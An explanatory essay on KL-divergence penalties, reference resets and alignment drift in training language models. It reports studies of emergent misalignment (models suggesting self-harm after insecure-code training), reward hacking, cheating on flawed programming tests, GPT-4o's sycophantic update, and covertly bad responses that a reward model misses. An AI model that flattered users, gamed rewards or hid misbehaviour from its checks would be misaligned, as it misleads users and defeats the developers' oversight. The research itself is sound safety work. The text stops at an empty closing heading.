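When validation scores fell or stopped improving, the researchers replaced the reference with a recent snapshot of the policy and cleared the optimiser's record of past gradients. Programming scores dropped sharply when the first run was extended, then improved after a reset. Across all the runs, average scores rose by 14.7% on mathematics, 13.9% on programming and 54.8% on logic puzzles. But the researchers also changed the data, the reward, the number of samples and the length limit between runs, so the resets alone may not explain these gains.

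These are all task scores, and the evaluation did not cover safety. The researchers monitored KL divergence, but from the reference in use at the time, so the figure is a poor measure of how far the model had moved from its starting point. They recommend resetting the reference especially after a spike in KL divergence. But a spike could also mean that the model has started behaving badly, in which case a snapshot taken afterwards would make that behaviour the new standard.

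Other developers replace the reference on a schedule. *Mitigating Visual Hallucinations via Semantic Curriculum Preference Optimization in MLLMs* (2025) uses progressively harder examples to train models that interpret images, and resets the reference after each stage so that the distant original doesn't hold back later stages. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) refreshes the reference periodically while training a model to reason more briefly, because a policy that changes too fast can lose its ability to reason. A moving reference guards against one large jump, but it doesn't limit how far many small moves in the same direction can take the model.

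*Why Alignment Must Precede Distillation* (2025) observes that developers almost always keep the initial SFT model as the reference throughout a single round of preference training. A chain of references therefore usually forms only across rounds.

### Whether resets only loosen the penalty

In experiments, lowering β did not produce the same model as resetting the reference, so the β/N result does not describe everything that resets do. *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment* (Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2025) tested moving references in DPO and two similar methods. One version copied the policy into the reference at fixed intervals. Another blended some of the policy's parameters into the reference at every step.

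Replacing the reference model with a copy of the model being trained every 32 steps raised DPO's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a test of general instructions, from 18.2% to 27.7% for an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 base model. For a version of Llama already trained to follow instructions, the win rate rose less, from 40.3% to 42.8%.

Gorbatovski and colleagues also measured how far a smaller model, Pythia 2.8B, had moved from its original SFT version. GPT-4 rated its responses to 150 provocative prompts, including jailbreaks (prompts written to get round a model's refusals), for qualities such as helpfulness and harmlessness. When the model stayed close to the SFT version, fixed and moving references led to similar ratings. As it moved further away, ratings fell sooner with the fixed reference than with the moving one, which also reached a higher peak. Lowering β alone did not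 achieve the same ratings.

Resetting the reference model too often hurt performance. On a summarising task, Pythia 2.8B with resets every 64 steps lost 59.6% of its comparisons with ordinary DPO. With resets every 512 steps, it won 47.4% and lost 42.0%. This would be expected if very frequent resets nearly remove the penalty, although resets every 32 steps worked well for the Llama models.

Ackermann and colleagues tested the β/N result more directly, using a large reward model as the true reward for summaries. They trained one Pythia 1B model at β = 0.3, resetting the reference every 200 steps, and another at β = 0.06 with a fixed reference. After 1,200 steps the two had roughly the same proxy reward, as the formula predicts, but the true reward was significantly higher with resets. No fixed β matched that true reward, and neither did keeping the original reference while dividing β by 2,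 3 and so on in successive stages.

The proposed explanation is that a long stage gives the policy time to settle in a region where the proxy reward is flatter and more accurate. The next stage's penalty then keeps the policy near that region, which a weaker penalty against the original model would not do. The formula misses this effect because it describes only the end point of training, and the route also matters.

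The benefit of resets varied by task and model. For summaries, resets raised Pythia 1B's win rate against a reference response from 62.2% to 78.1%, but left a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model at about 82%. On the earlier instruction-following task, resets did about as well as an ordinary KL penalty for the two smaller Qwen models, but were 3.6 percentage points worse for the largest. Ackermann and colleagues measured both reward and divergence from the initial model in the summarising experiments, but none of their tasks tested safety.

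A reset doesn't always reduce quality, but these experiments could detect only the qualities that GPT-4 or the larger reward model scored. If the proxy reward favours some behaviour that neither penalises, the match in proxy reward suggests that resets would let that behaviour accumulate much as a lower β would.

### Keeping some pull towards the original

An older method resets the policy instead of the reference. *Language Model Alignment with Elastic Reset* (2023) keeps a running average of the policy's parameters, weighted toward recent versions. At intervals, the training code replaces the policy with this average, then restarts the average from the initial model. Each reset moves the policy part of the way back to the initial model, and the policy quickly recovers the lost reward.

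The researchers reported higher reward with less drift in the same number of steps. They tested the method on a small translation task, on film-review sentiment and on a LLaMA-7B-based chatbot for technical questions. These tasks are better tests of whether a model keeps its command of language and stays useful than of whether it stays safe.

A newer approach penalises distance from two models at once. He, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF*, maximise

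expected advantage − β × [α × KL(policy || original) + (1 − α) × KL(policy || current)]

The advantage is a response's reward minus the average reward for its prompt. He and colleagues prove that the two penalties, one against the original model and one against the current policy (the policy just before the update), act like a single penalty against a blended reference. The blend's probabilities are proportional to original^α × current^(1−α), where the weight α runs from 0 to 1. As the policy improves, the blend moves only part of the way with it.

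The objective also determines how far the model finally drifts. When training settles, the policy matches its previous version, so the second penalty vanishes and only the penalty against the original model remains, with coefficient α × β. With β = 0.05 and α = 0.1, both used in the experiments, this coefficient is 0.005. The Gaussian example would then settle 40 units from the original model, at a KL divergence of 800 nats. This is ten times the distance reached with a fixed reference at β = 0.05, but if α were 0, the model would keep drifting without ever settling.

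He and colleagues found that lowering α improved performance, but at α = 0 the model began to hack the reward. It wrote needlessly long responses, 8% of which never ended properly. Even a small pull towards the original model prevented this.

Adding both penalties to PPO raised its win rate against the original model from 80.9% to 88.4% on a helpfulness task. He and colleagues then built a simpler method on the same objective, which fine-tunes the model on its own responses. It gives more weight to responses with a high advantage and less to those the original model was unlikely to produce. Averaged over summarising, helpfulness and harmlessness, this method won 92.4% of comparisons with the original model, while GRPO won 85.2%. On harmlessness alone, the figures were 85.8% and 85.5%, a difference within the margin of error, so the moving blend had no clear effect on safety there.

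The plot of reward against divergence uses the blended penalty as the measure of divergence for the simpler method. At α = 0.1, that measure counts only a tenth of the divergence from the original model, so it can be low even if the model has moved a long way.

Some researchers use a similar method to train image generators. *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation* (2026) attributes reward hacking partly to a moving reference that drifts away from the pretrained model, and adds a KL penalty against a fixed reference. This penalty is weaker on samples with low rewards, to allow larger corrections, and stronger on samples with high rewards, where the policy is more likely to be exploiting a flaw in the reward model.

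### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Changes can also add up within one update. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, made it noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later.

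For each such update, OpenAI tests many small adjustments to training independently and then combines them. This update included changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data, one of which added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial on its own, but that together they may have made the model sycophantic. It believed the changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and noted that user ratings can favour agreeable responses.

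Changes that look harmless when tested separately can make flattery common when combined. In an invented example, the reference model flatters in 10% of responses, β is 0.01 and the combined reward scores flattery 0.06 below the alternatives. Three proposed changes each raise flattery's score by 0.03. With any one of them, flattery still scores 0.03 below the alternatives, and training cuts it to 0.6% of responses. With any two, the scores are equal and flattery stays at 10%. With all three, flattery scores 0.03 above the alternatives and rises to 69%.

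OpenAI also tested the combined model. The standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy and released the model based on the other results.

The account gives no KL figures and doesn't identify the reference model, so it can't show whether a KL penalty was too weak or whether a reset played any part. OpenAI also combined the changes in one update rather than adding them over successive stages. The case illustrates only how changes that look harmless separately can accumulate. It doesn't test whether corrective training works, because OpenAI first adjusted the model's standing instructions and then restored the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

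## Holding a model to an aligned reference while it learns something new

Fine-tuning an aligned model on one task can change its behaviour on unrelated questions. A KL penalty with the aligned model as its reference should limit such changes, but it also makes the task harder to learn. Training code usually computes the penalty only on the new task's prompts, so its value as a safeguard depends on whether a model that stays close to the reference on those prompts also stays close on others.

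### Emergent misalignment

Betley and colleagues discovered emergent misalignment in 2025, when they trained language models to answer ordinary programming requests with code that had hidden security flaws. The models also began to express racist and sexist views, and to suggest self-harm in reply to everyday questions unrelated to code.

Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2026), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, describe later work that produced emergent misalignment with seemingly harmless data, such as unpopular aesthetic preferences, and in models with as few as 0.5 billion parameters. But *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports a consistent effect in only 2 of 12 open models, and finds it concentrated in models above 200 billion parameters. Models mastered the new task before they became misaligned, so in most cases stopping early avoided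 the misalignment and kept over 90% of the task performance.

### What the penalty prevented

Kaczér and colleagues looked for safeguards that a company could build into a fine-tuning service. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on four datasets of subtly harmful answers, one of insecure code and three of bad legal, medical and security advice, with 5,400 examples from each. The usual supervised loss falls as the model gives the example answers a higher probability. They added a penalty to this loss, equal to 0.1 times the KL divergence from the original model on the same examples. The 0.1 isn't comparable with a β in RLHF, because the penalty here is weighed against a supervised loss instead of a reward.

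They then asked each model eight open-ended questions unrelated to the training data, each in three formats. GPT-4o-mini scored the answers from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence. They used the same test on 30 held-out questions from each training domain to see whether the model had learned the narrow behaviour. The table shows the share of misaligned answers.

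| Training data | General questions, no penalty | General questions, KL penalty | Trained domain, no penalty | Trained domain, KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 4.0% | 0.4% | 51.6% | 25.7% |
| Legal | 25.3% | 2.2% | 22.7% | 8.7% |
| Medical | 19.8% | 1.6% | 51.7% | 35.8% |
| Security | 26.3% | 2.0% | 16.8% | 6.6% |

The penalty removed at least 90% of the general misalignment on every dataset. It also kept the model coherent. After training on the legal dataset, about 23% of answers to general questions were incoherent without the penalty and 2% with it. But the original model gave misaligned answers only 0.08% of the time, and training with the penalty still made them 5 to 28 times as common. Each figure comes from a single run, though a 32-billion-parameter model showed a similar pattern.

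The penalty also worked on questions where it wasn't computed. This may be because a general tendency towards harmful answers changes the answers to the training questions too, so penalising those changes restrains the tendency everywhere. The narrow behaviour weakened by 31% to 62%, but the general behaviour fell further, so the penalty didn't shrink everything the model learned by the same proportion. However, it may have acted as a form of early stopping. If models learn the task first and become misaligned later, as *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* found, anything that slows training would reduce the general harm more than the narrow harm.

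Kaczér and colleagues also tried to keep the model close to the original by penalising changes in its internal activations, but this had almost no effect. After legal training with this penalty, 26.8% of the model's general answers were misaligned, slightly more than with no safeguard.

### What the penalty blocked

A fine-tuning service also has to let customers teach a model new things. To test this, Kaczér and colleagues wrote algebra exercises in which the symbols for adding, subtracting, multiplying and dividing swap meanings. Ordinary fine-tuning brought the model to 30%, 34% and 38% accuracy on three altered versions of the exercises. With the KL penalty, the model scored 0%, 1% and 0%, the same as the original model. On exercises with the usual meanings, the model trained with the penalty scored 48%, and the model fine-tuned without it scored 37%.

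The original model presumably gave the swapped answers very low probability, but that alone doesn't explain such a complete failure. Suppose the original model gives a one-token swapped answer a probability of one in a million, and the fine-tuned model gives it probability q. The supervised loss is −ln q, which grows without limit as q approaches zero. With a penalty of 0.1 × KL(fine-tuned ‖ original), the combined loss is lowest when q is about 69%, so the objective should have allowed substantial learning. Details of the run, such as its length or how the code averaged the two terms over tokens, probably also contributed to the failure.

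A more realistic task, reading comprehension in Faroese, gave the opposite result. Faroese has about 70,000 speakers, and developers rarely include it in fine-tuning data. The original model scored 0%, ordinary fine-tuning raised the score to 41.6%, and fine-tuning with the penalty raised it to 44.6%. The advantage persisted when the researchers used other random seeds. The answers in this test are phrases from the passage, so the model may have needed to learn a format and some vocabulary more than to overturn what it already knew.

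Kaczér and colleagues also ran a small reinforcement learning test on school mathematics. GRPO raised a 3-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 66.3% to 90.7% without a penalty, and to 87.7% with a penalty weight of β = 0.1. They didn't measure misalignment in that comparison, so their evidence that the penalty prevents general harm comes only from supervised fine-tuning.

### Mixing in safety data

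A developer can add examples of good behaviour to the training data instead of penalising change. Kaczér and colleagues added 5% extra data, about 270 examples, from a collection of ordinary helpful answers to harmless requests. They compared random examples with examples chosen as follows.

1. Train several misaligned models on harmful data from domains other than the customer's.
2. For each candidate example, compute the average loss per token under the aligned model and under the misaligned models.
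3. Rank the examples by how much higher the misaligned models' loss is, as a proportion of the aligned model's loss.
4. Discard refusals, because too many of them made the trained model answer incoherently.
5. Mix the highest-ranked examples into the customer's data.

An example with a loss of 0.8 under the aligned model and 1.2 under the misaligned ones would score about 0.5. A misaligned model is less likely than the aligned model to give such an answer, so training on it pushes against misalignment. The table compares the share of answers to general questions that were misaligned.

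| Training data | KL penalty | Random safety data | Selected safety data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 0.4% | 0.6% | 0.3% |
| Legal | 2.2% | 2.3% | 0.8% |
| Medical | 1.6% | 4.4% | 1.5% |
| Security | 2.0% | 1.4% | 1.3% |

Selected data did slightly better than the penalty at preventing general misalignment and interfered much less with learning. The model learned the altered algebra as well as it did under ordinary fine-tuning. It also fully learned the narrow harmful behaviour, which shows that the method preserves what the customer wants to teach, but this is of little benefit when the customer is teaching it to write insecure code. The penalty was clearly better at keeping answers coherent. With selected data, between 11% and 15% of general answers were incoherent, compared with 2% or less under the penalty for most datasets.

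To select the data, a developer must also already have models that show the kind of misalignment to prevent, whereas a KL penalty requires only a good reference model. The selection worked for insecure code even though the misaligned models had learned from bad legal, medical and security advice, so their training data need not closely match the new data.

### When the penalty ends

The protection from a KL penalty may not last once the penalty is removed. Kaczér and colleagues summarise work by Soligo and colleagues (2026), who found that models learn general misalignment more easily than narrow misalignment. General misalignment requires a smaller change to the parameters, as measured by the norm (the length of the change, treating each parameter as a coordinate), and gives a more stable solution. A KL penalty suppressed the general misalignment, but minimal training without the penalty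 was enough for the misalignment to generalise.

An invented example shows how this could happen. Suppose two numbers, a general tendency and a legal tendency, control how likely a model is to give harmful answers. Raising the general tendency by 1 adds 3 to the log-odds of a harmful answer on every topic, and raising the legal tendency by 1 adds 1 on legal questions only. The training data contains harmful legal advice, and fitting it requires raising the log-odds on legal questions by 10.

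The model could do this by raising only the legal tendency, by 10 units, or by raising the general tendency by 3 and the legal tendency by 1, a change of length √(3² + 1²), or about 3.2. Gradient descent makes the smaller change, because the general tendency has three times the effect on the loss and so moves three times as far in each step. The log-odds of harmful answers on all other topics then rise by 9.

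A penalty computed on those other topics would penalise changes to the model's general tendency but not changes specific to legal questions. If developers then remove the penalty and continue training on the same data, each step again moves the general tendency three times as far. Raising the log-odds by another 5 on legal questions would also raise them by 4.5 on every other topic, enough to take a harmful behaviour from 0.1% of answers to 8%.

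In this account, the penalty changes where training ends but not which solution the data favours. It keeps the harm narrow only while developers apply it. Further training without the penalty, whether by a customer or in a later stage, could therefore make the model harmful more generally. Using the narrowly trained model as the new reference would be less dangerous than dropping the penalty, since that model still answers other questions well and the penalty would still resist changes to those answers.

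Safeguards inside the network can fail in a similar way. *BLOCK-EM* (2026) identifies a few internal features that control the misaligned behaviour and discourages training from strengthening them. This reduced emergent misalignment by up to 95% across six domains, but the misalignment returned under prolonged fine-tuning. The evidence suggests that the behaviour had come to rely on other features or layers.

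*On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) nevertheless uses a KL penalty that weakens as training proceeds. The penalty is meant to counter subliminal learning, in which a model picks up another model's traits from data that seems unrelated to them. Weakening it makes sense if the trait takes hold mainly at the start of training. The findings about emergent misalignment are a reason not to assume that it also takes hold mainly at the start.

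### Whether divergence predicts forgetting

A model can also lose skills as it learns a new task, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) claims that KL divergence from the original model, measured on the new task, predicts how much the model forgets. If so, developers could preserve old skills by limiting this divergence, which they can compute without data from old tasks.

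They trained Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct to do mathematics, answer chemistry questions and use software tools, and a 7-billion-parameter robot controller to pick up a can. For each task they trained dozens of models with different settings, some by supervised fine-tuning and others by reinforcement learning (GRPO) with no KL penalty. They then tested the language models on six other benchmarks, including tests of general knowledge, common sense and programming. At the same accuracy on the new task, the models trained by reinforcement learning had forgotten much less than the fine-tuned ones.

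To find out why, Shenfeld and colleagues built a version of the problem small enough to train to completion. They taught a simple network to recognise pictures of clothes and to tell odd handwritten digits from even ones, then trained it further on the digits alone and measured how much it forgot about clothes. Any even label counted as correct for an even digit, so the network could reach perfect accuracy in many ways, some much further from the original network than others.

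Forgetting plotted against KL divergence fell on a single curve, regardless of training method. With the reference first in the divergence, a quadratic fit explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in the small network and 71% in the language models. With the policy first, as in the usual RLHF penalty, the fit explained 93% in the small network. Measures of how far the network's parameters had moved explained only 34% to 58%.

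Reinforcement learning might reduce both divergence and forgetting for some other reason, so a correlation between the two doesn't show that divergence matters. To test this, Shenfeld and colleagues calculated which perfectly accurate labels would keep the small network closest to the original, then used those labels for supervised training. The resulting network forgot less than the one trained by reinforcement learning. The choice of target mattered more than the training method, at least in a network simple enough for them to calculate the best target.

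### Why learning from its own responses keeps a model close

Reinforcement learning is usually on-policy, meaning the model learns from responses it has just produced, so they are ones it already gives sometimes. Supervised fine-tuning pulls the model towards the answers in the dataset, even if it would almost never have written them.

Suppose the original model gives one correct answer 15% of the time, a second correct answer 5% of the time and wrong answers otherwise. If training keeps only the correct responses, in their original proportions, the model ends up giving the first answer 75% of the time and the second 25%. Its divergence from the original, KL(trained ‖ original), is ln 5, or 1.6 nats. If the model instead learns to give only the second answer, it is just as accurate, but the divergence is ln 20, or 3.0 nats.

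Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, among policies that are always right, the one obtained by keeping only the correct responses has the smallest possible divergence. Under some assumptions about the network, reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 or 0 converges to the closest such policy that the network can represent. The formula for the optimal penalised policy gives the same end point as β approaches zero, so a KL penalty isn't needed to choose the nearest solution. The penalty stops the policy short of that solution, so some wrong answers remain.

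In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) used GRPO to train Llama and Qwen models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on instruction following, general knowledge and arithmetic, with the KL penalty (β = 0.05) and without it (β = 0). The balance between learning and forgetting was similar in both cases, except when Llama models learned to follow instructions. Supervised training also caused little forgetting if the model generated fresh responses to train on at the start of each pass through the data. Training a model on its own fresh responses therefore seems to protect its skills more than the penalty does.

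Chen and colleagues found a weaker link between divergence and forgetting, with a correlation of 0.52. Qwen 1.5B lost 14.0 percentage points on other tasks when it learned general knowledge from its own filtered answers, at a divergence of 3.0. It lost only 0.9 points when it learned arithmetic by GRPO, even though the divergence was much larger, at 34.9. Comparisons across tasks are rough, because response lengths differ and the researchers estimated each divergence from 100 examples.

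### Measuring on the prompts that matter

A KL divergence measured on new prompts may miss changes in behaviour on old ones. *Interference and Retention in Continual Learning* (2026) shows why it is better to measure it on the old prompts. If a model has fully learned an old task, so that its predictions match the data, then forgetting, measured as the increase in supervised loss on that task, exactly equals the KL divergence between the model's old and new predictions on it, with the old predictions as the first argument. In the example with 90% honest and 10% flattering responses, a change to 50% each would raise the loss on the old data by 0.368 nats.

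*RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives a related guarantee for rewards. If an old task's reward lies between 0 and 1, its average can't fall by more than the square root of half the KL divergence per response on that task's prompts. A divergence of 0.02 nats limits the fall to 10 percentage points. At 2 nats the limit is 100 points, which guarantees nothing. Divergence measured on a different task's prompts doesn't give such a bound.

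The experiment trained vision-language models on five tasks in sequence, from medical textbooks to financial charts. The table shows average accuracy on the tasks, measured right after training on each one and again at the end of the sequence.

| Model and training | Right after each task | After all five tasks | Fall, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2B, GRPO without penalty | 55.9% | 44.3% | 11.6 |
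| 2B, GRPO with KL penalty | 48.8% | 42.3% | 6.5 |
| 4B, GRPO without penalty | 59.3% | 48.5% | 10.9 |
| 4B, GRPO with KL penalty | 58.7% | 52.2% | 6.5 |
| 4B, supervised fine-tuning | 62.8% | 40.3% | 22.5 |

Luo and colleagues conclude that a penalty on the current task limits learning without reliably preventing forgetting, but their results are more favourable to the penalty. With it, models of both sizes forgot less, and the larger one's final accuracy was 3.7 points higher. The smaller model, though, learned so much less with the penalty that its final accuracy was lower, and all the penalised models still forgot a good deal. The results support the claim in *RL's Razor* that models forget less under reinforcement learning than under supervised training, but not the claim that they forget almost nothing.

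Their own method doesn't need the old prompts. After each task, the training code marks the parameters that moved most, on the assumption that the task depends on them, and penalises moving them further during later tasks. With this method, the 4-billion-parameter model reached a final accuracy of 67.3%, compared with 55.9% for the best competing method, and diverged much less on old tasks. Protecting an equally large random set of parameters barely helped. Shenfeld and colleagues had found that parameter movement predicts forgetting poorly, but they measured movement across the whole network, which may hide movement in the few parameters that matter.

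### When the old behaviour is not in the target

Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training*, analyse forgetting in a model with only two kinds of output, old and new. Let w be the share of its output that is old behaviour. If the two kinds don't overlap, supervised training on new data alone minimises

ln(1/(1 − w)) + a term for how well the model fits the new behaviour

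The first term is smallest at w = 0, so training discards the old behaviour completely, even if the model had learned it perfectly. Reinforcement learning instead minimises the divergence from a target distribution, with the policy first. If the target contains a share a of old behaviour, the part that depends on w is

w × ln(w/a) + (1 − w) × ln((1 − w)/(1 − a))

which is smallest at w = a. The model keeps as much of the old behaviour as the target contains. When the two kinds overlap slightly, training also distorts the old behaviour, but the distortion shrinks exponentially as they become more distinct.

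This protection depends on the target, which under a KL penalty is the reference model reweighted by exp(reward/β). Suppose the reference shows the old behaviour 90% of the time and the new behaviour 10%, but the old behaviour's reward is lower by 1. At β = 0.1, the target shows the old behaviour only 0.04% of the time. Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan find that one recent method can likewise abandon the lower-reward behaviour unless its KL penalty is strong enough. They also show that a method whose target reweights a frozen reference can preserve only behaviour that the reference already has.

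Their model has no prompts, which limits what it implies for language models. If a fraction of its supervised training data is old examples, it keeps exactly that fraction of the old behaviour, so 5% safety data would preserve only 5%. Kaczér and colleagues preserved far more with 5%, presumably because a language model can learn to give harmful answers to legal questions while still giving good answers to other questions.

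### Losing skills and losing safety

These studies of forgetting provide little evidence about safety on its own. Shenfeld and colleagues tested truthfulness but not whether models refuse harmful requests. Luo and colleagues tested accuracy and hallucination. Chen and colleagues included two safety datasets, but their measure of forgetting averages the results with those for mathematics and other skills, so a model could keep its average score while becoming less safe.

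Emergent misalignment also differs from an ordinary loss of skill because, on the whole, it depends far more on the content of the data than on further training itself. If fine-tuning only eroded earlier safety training, harmless data from the same field should do similar damage. Kaczér and colleagues trained the model on good legal advice as well as bad, and it gave misaligned answers to 0.3% of general questions after the good advice and 25.3% after the bad. For medicine, the figures were 0% and 19.8%. The difference was smaller for code, with 1.3% after secure code and 4.0% after insecure code, so some erosion may have occurred there.

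*Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* (2025) treats safety separately from skill in reinforcement learning with automatic checks. It bounds the change in a model's safety score by the covariance between safety and success. The bound follows from the formula for the optimal policy, which makes successful responses more common. If successful responses are exactly as safe as unsuccessful ones, safety stays the same however much the model improves. But if half of the original responses succeed, and 80% of the successes and all of the failures are safe, training that leaves only successes would lower safety from 90% to 80%. In the AISI experiments on flawed programming tests, cheating was nearly the only way to succeed, so success and bad behaviour were correlated.

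This theory treats each prompt separately and predicts no change on prompts where the reward is zero. But real networks use the same parameters for every prompt, so training on some prompts can change behaviour on very different ones, as emergent misalignment shows.

Developers who use KL divergence to detect a loss of safety should therefore measure it on prompts where safety is at stake. Suppose harmful requests make up 1% of all prompts, and fine-tuning lowers the model's refusal rate on them from 99% to 89%. If nothing else changes, KL(reference ‖ fine-tuned) averaged over all prompts is about 0.0008 nats, which is easy to overlook. On the harmful requests alone it is 0.08 nats, and the bound from Luo and colleagues then guarantees that the refusal rate has fallen by at most 20 percentage points.

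## Whether small corrective updates bring a drifted model back

A developer who finds that a model flatters more than it used to, or refuses fewer harmful requests, can train it again. If that training includes a KL penalty, the penalty's formula determines how much good behaviour returns once training converges. Training may not get that far, because it relies on the responses the model produces and on a reward that may miss part of the fault.

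### The correction in numbers

Suppose a drifted model behaves well in 1% of its responses, and corrective training gives good behaviour 1 more reward than bad behaviour. The drifted model is the reference. By the log-odds rule, training raises the log-odds of good behaviour by 1/β. The odds start at 1 to 99, so

odds of good behaviour after training = (1/99) × exp(1/β)

At β = 1 the odds become 0.027, and the model behaves well 2.7% of the time. At β = 0.1 they become 222, and it behaves well 99.6% of the time. Reaching 50% takes a β of about 0.22, and reaching 99% takes about 0.11.

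A nearly complete return has a divergence of about 4.6 nats from the drifted model. At β = 1 the penalty is therefore 4.6, while the return can raise the average reward by at most 0.99. At β = 0.1 the penalty is only 0.46. A reward gap of 10 at β = 1 would also give 99.6%. Developers set both β and the reward gap, so they can strengthen a correction that turns out too weak.

Repeating the β = 1 correction with the same reference model ends at 2.7% again, because the formula doesn't depend on the policy's starting point. If developers instead replace the reference with the newest model after each round, each round adds another 1 to the log-odds.

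| Rounds of correction at β = 1 | Good behaviour, same reference | Good behaviour, reference replaced each round |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7% | 2.7% |
| 3 | 2.7% | 17% |
| 5 | 2.7% | 60% |
| 7 | 2.7% | 92% |
| 10 | 2.7% | 99.6% |

Ten rounds match a single round at β = 0.1, as the β/N result predicts. The resets let small repairs accumulate as well as small harmful changes.

Developers who still have the original model can do better by using it as the reference. If it behaved well 99% of the time, one round at β = 1 brings the drifted model to 99.6%, because the penalty now pulls it towards good behaviour.

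The table also assumes that nothing undoes any of the correction between rounds. If ordinary training after each correction lowers the log-odds by 0.5, ten rounds bring the model only to 60%. If it lowers them by 1, the model never improves. The rest of training can therefore undo small corrections even if there is nothing wrong with the penalty.

### Good behaviour that never appears in the samples

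Reinforcement learning can't reinforce good behaviour that the model never samples. Under GRPO, a group in which every response earns the same reward provides no learning signal. When good behaviour has a probability of 1%, only 7.7% of groups of eight contain a good response. Groups of 32 raise that to about 28%, so training would start slowly but would have some good responses to reinforce.

If drift has made the good behaviour as rare as one response in a million, most training runs would never sample it, even though the formula implies that the optimal policy at β = 0.05 would produce it 99.8% of the time.

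Supervised fine-tuning avoids this problem because developers write the good responses themselves. In a choice between two kinds of response, let p be the probability of the good one. The average push on its log-odds, leaving out any penalty, is

- p × (1 − p) × reward gap, in reinforcement learning
- 1 − p, in supervised fine-tuning on good examples

At p = 1% and a reward gap of 1, the supervised push is 0.99 and the reinforcement learning push is 0.0099. When p is one in a million, the supervised push is a million times stronger than the reinforcement learning push. The two methods use different learning rates, so these ratios don't directly show how much faster supervised training would be, but they help explain why most of the published repair experiments use supervised examples. They are also a reason to correct drift early, while the good behaviour is still common enough to sample.

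### Faults that the corrective reward cannot detect

A correction changes only the behaviour that its reward distinguishes. Suppose 1% of the drifted model's responses are good, 98% are openly bad and 1% are bad in ways the reward model doesn't detect. The reward model gives 0 to the openly bad responses and 1 to the rest. At β = 0.1, training cuts the openly bad responses to 0.2% and raises the other two kinds to 49.9% each.

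By the developer's own measure, the model now behaves well 99.8% of the time. Neither a stronger correction nor a weaker penalty would help, because good and covertly bad responses earn the same reward and so keep the same ratio at every β. The developer needs either a better test or a reference model in which covertly bad responses are much rarer than good ones.

### The Alignment Drift Hypothesis

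So far the drift has been an assumption. Clymer, Westover and Khandelwal coined the term "Alignment Drift Hypothesis" for the idea that alignment tends to wear away as training continues. They support it partly with a counting argument, but their fine-tuning tests were inconclusive and they have doubts about it themselves.

A counting argument for drift is that further training could change a model's behaviour in many ways, and only a few of them leave the model behaving as its developers want. A change that nobody steers will therefore probably make its behaviour worse.

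The weakness of this argument is that gradient descent doesn't pick outcomes at random, so the number of bad outcomes is a poor guide to how likely training is to reach one. Almost every random change to a network would ruin its grammar, for example, yet models keep their grammar through long periods of further training because nearly every training example depends on it. The argument is stronger for behaviour that ordinary training doesn't exercise. A model that is learning chemistry needs grammar in every answer, but it may go through the whole dataset without having to refuse a request.

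Two invented models show what regular small corrections would do if drift occurred. In the first, a single number measures how far one trait has moved from its original value.

1. Each round of ordinary training adds a random step with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 1.
2. A correction then removes 10% of whatever distance has built up.
3. The two steps repeat for 100 rounds.

The typical distance after 100 rounds is 10 without corrections, but levels off at about 2.1 with them. If ordinary training instead adds 1 in the same direction every time, the distance reaches 100 without corrections and levels off at 9 with them. The corrections never bring the trait all the way back, but they stop it from moving further because each one removes a fixed percentage of the distance, which amounts to more as the distance grows. If the correction came only after every fifth round, the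 distance under this steady push would eventually settle at 45.

The second model adds a trait that changes in the same way but that the developers don't measure. Their corrections don't affect it, so it reaches a typical distance of 10, or 100 with a steady push, while the measured trait looks stable. This model assumes that correcting one trait doesn't affect others. Real networks use the same parameters for many behaviours, so a correction may improve or damage an unmeasured trait.

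Some behaviour that people call drift doesn't support the hypothesis. When a reward favours flattery and the model learns to flatter, training has produced the behaviour that was rewarded. The remedy is to change the reward, and frequent small corrections would be wasted if the model kept training on the old one. Experiments on emergent misalignment have a similar limitation, since the researchers trained the models on harmful data. A fair test of the hypothesis needs training data with nothing wrong with it.

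On that test, refusals are fragile. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, started with models that complied with almost no harmful requests. After fine-tuning on only 100 harmless examples, some complied with up to 85.7%. Random examples, and even those whose gradients conflicted least with safety training, did damage comparable to that of the few unusual, high-conflict examples that earlier work had blamed. Accuracy on science questions fell by only about 10% in their comparison.

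Results for broader values are mixed. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) instilled good behaviour during pretraining and found that it held up after further training on multiple-choice questions and Python code. But in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026), Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues found that training models on even the most upvoted answers from a chemistry forum caused some broad misalignment, though less than training on the most downvoted answers. Further training therefore wears away alignment for some behaviours and some data, but not all.

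*Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) studies models that learn several tasks in a row, and requires alignment drift to stay below a chosen tolerance throughout training, not only at the end. It measures drift by testing the model's safety while disturbing the parameters in several directions, which can show that a model is close to losing its safety before it becomes less safe in normal use. Running these tests during training takes a lot of computation, so the researchers instead look for the training examples that speed up drift.

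### Models that keep learning after release

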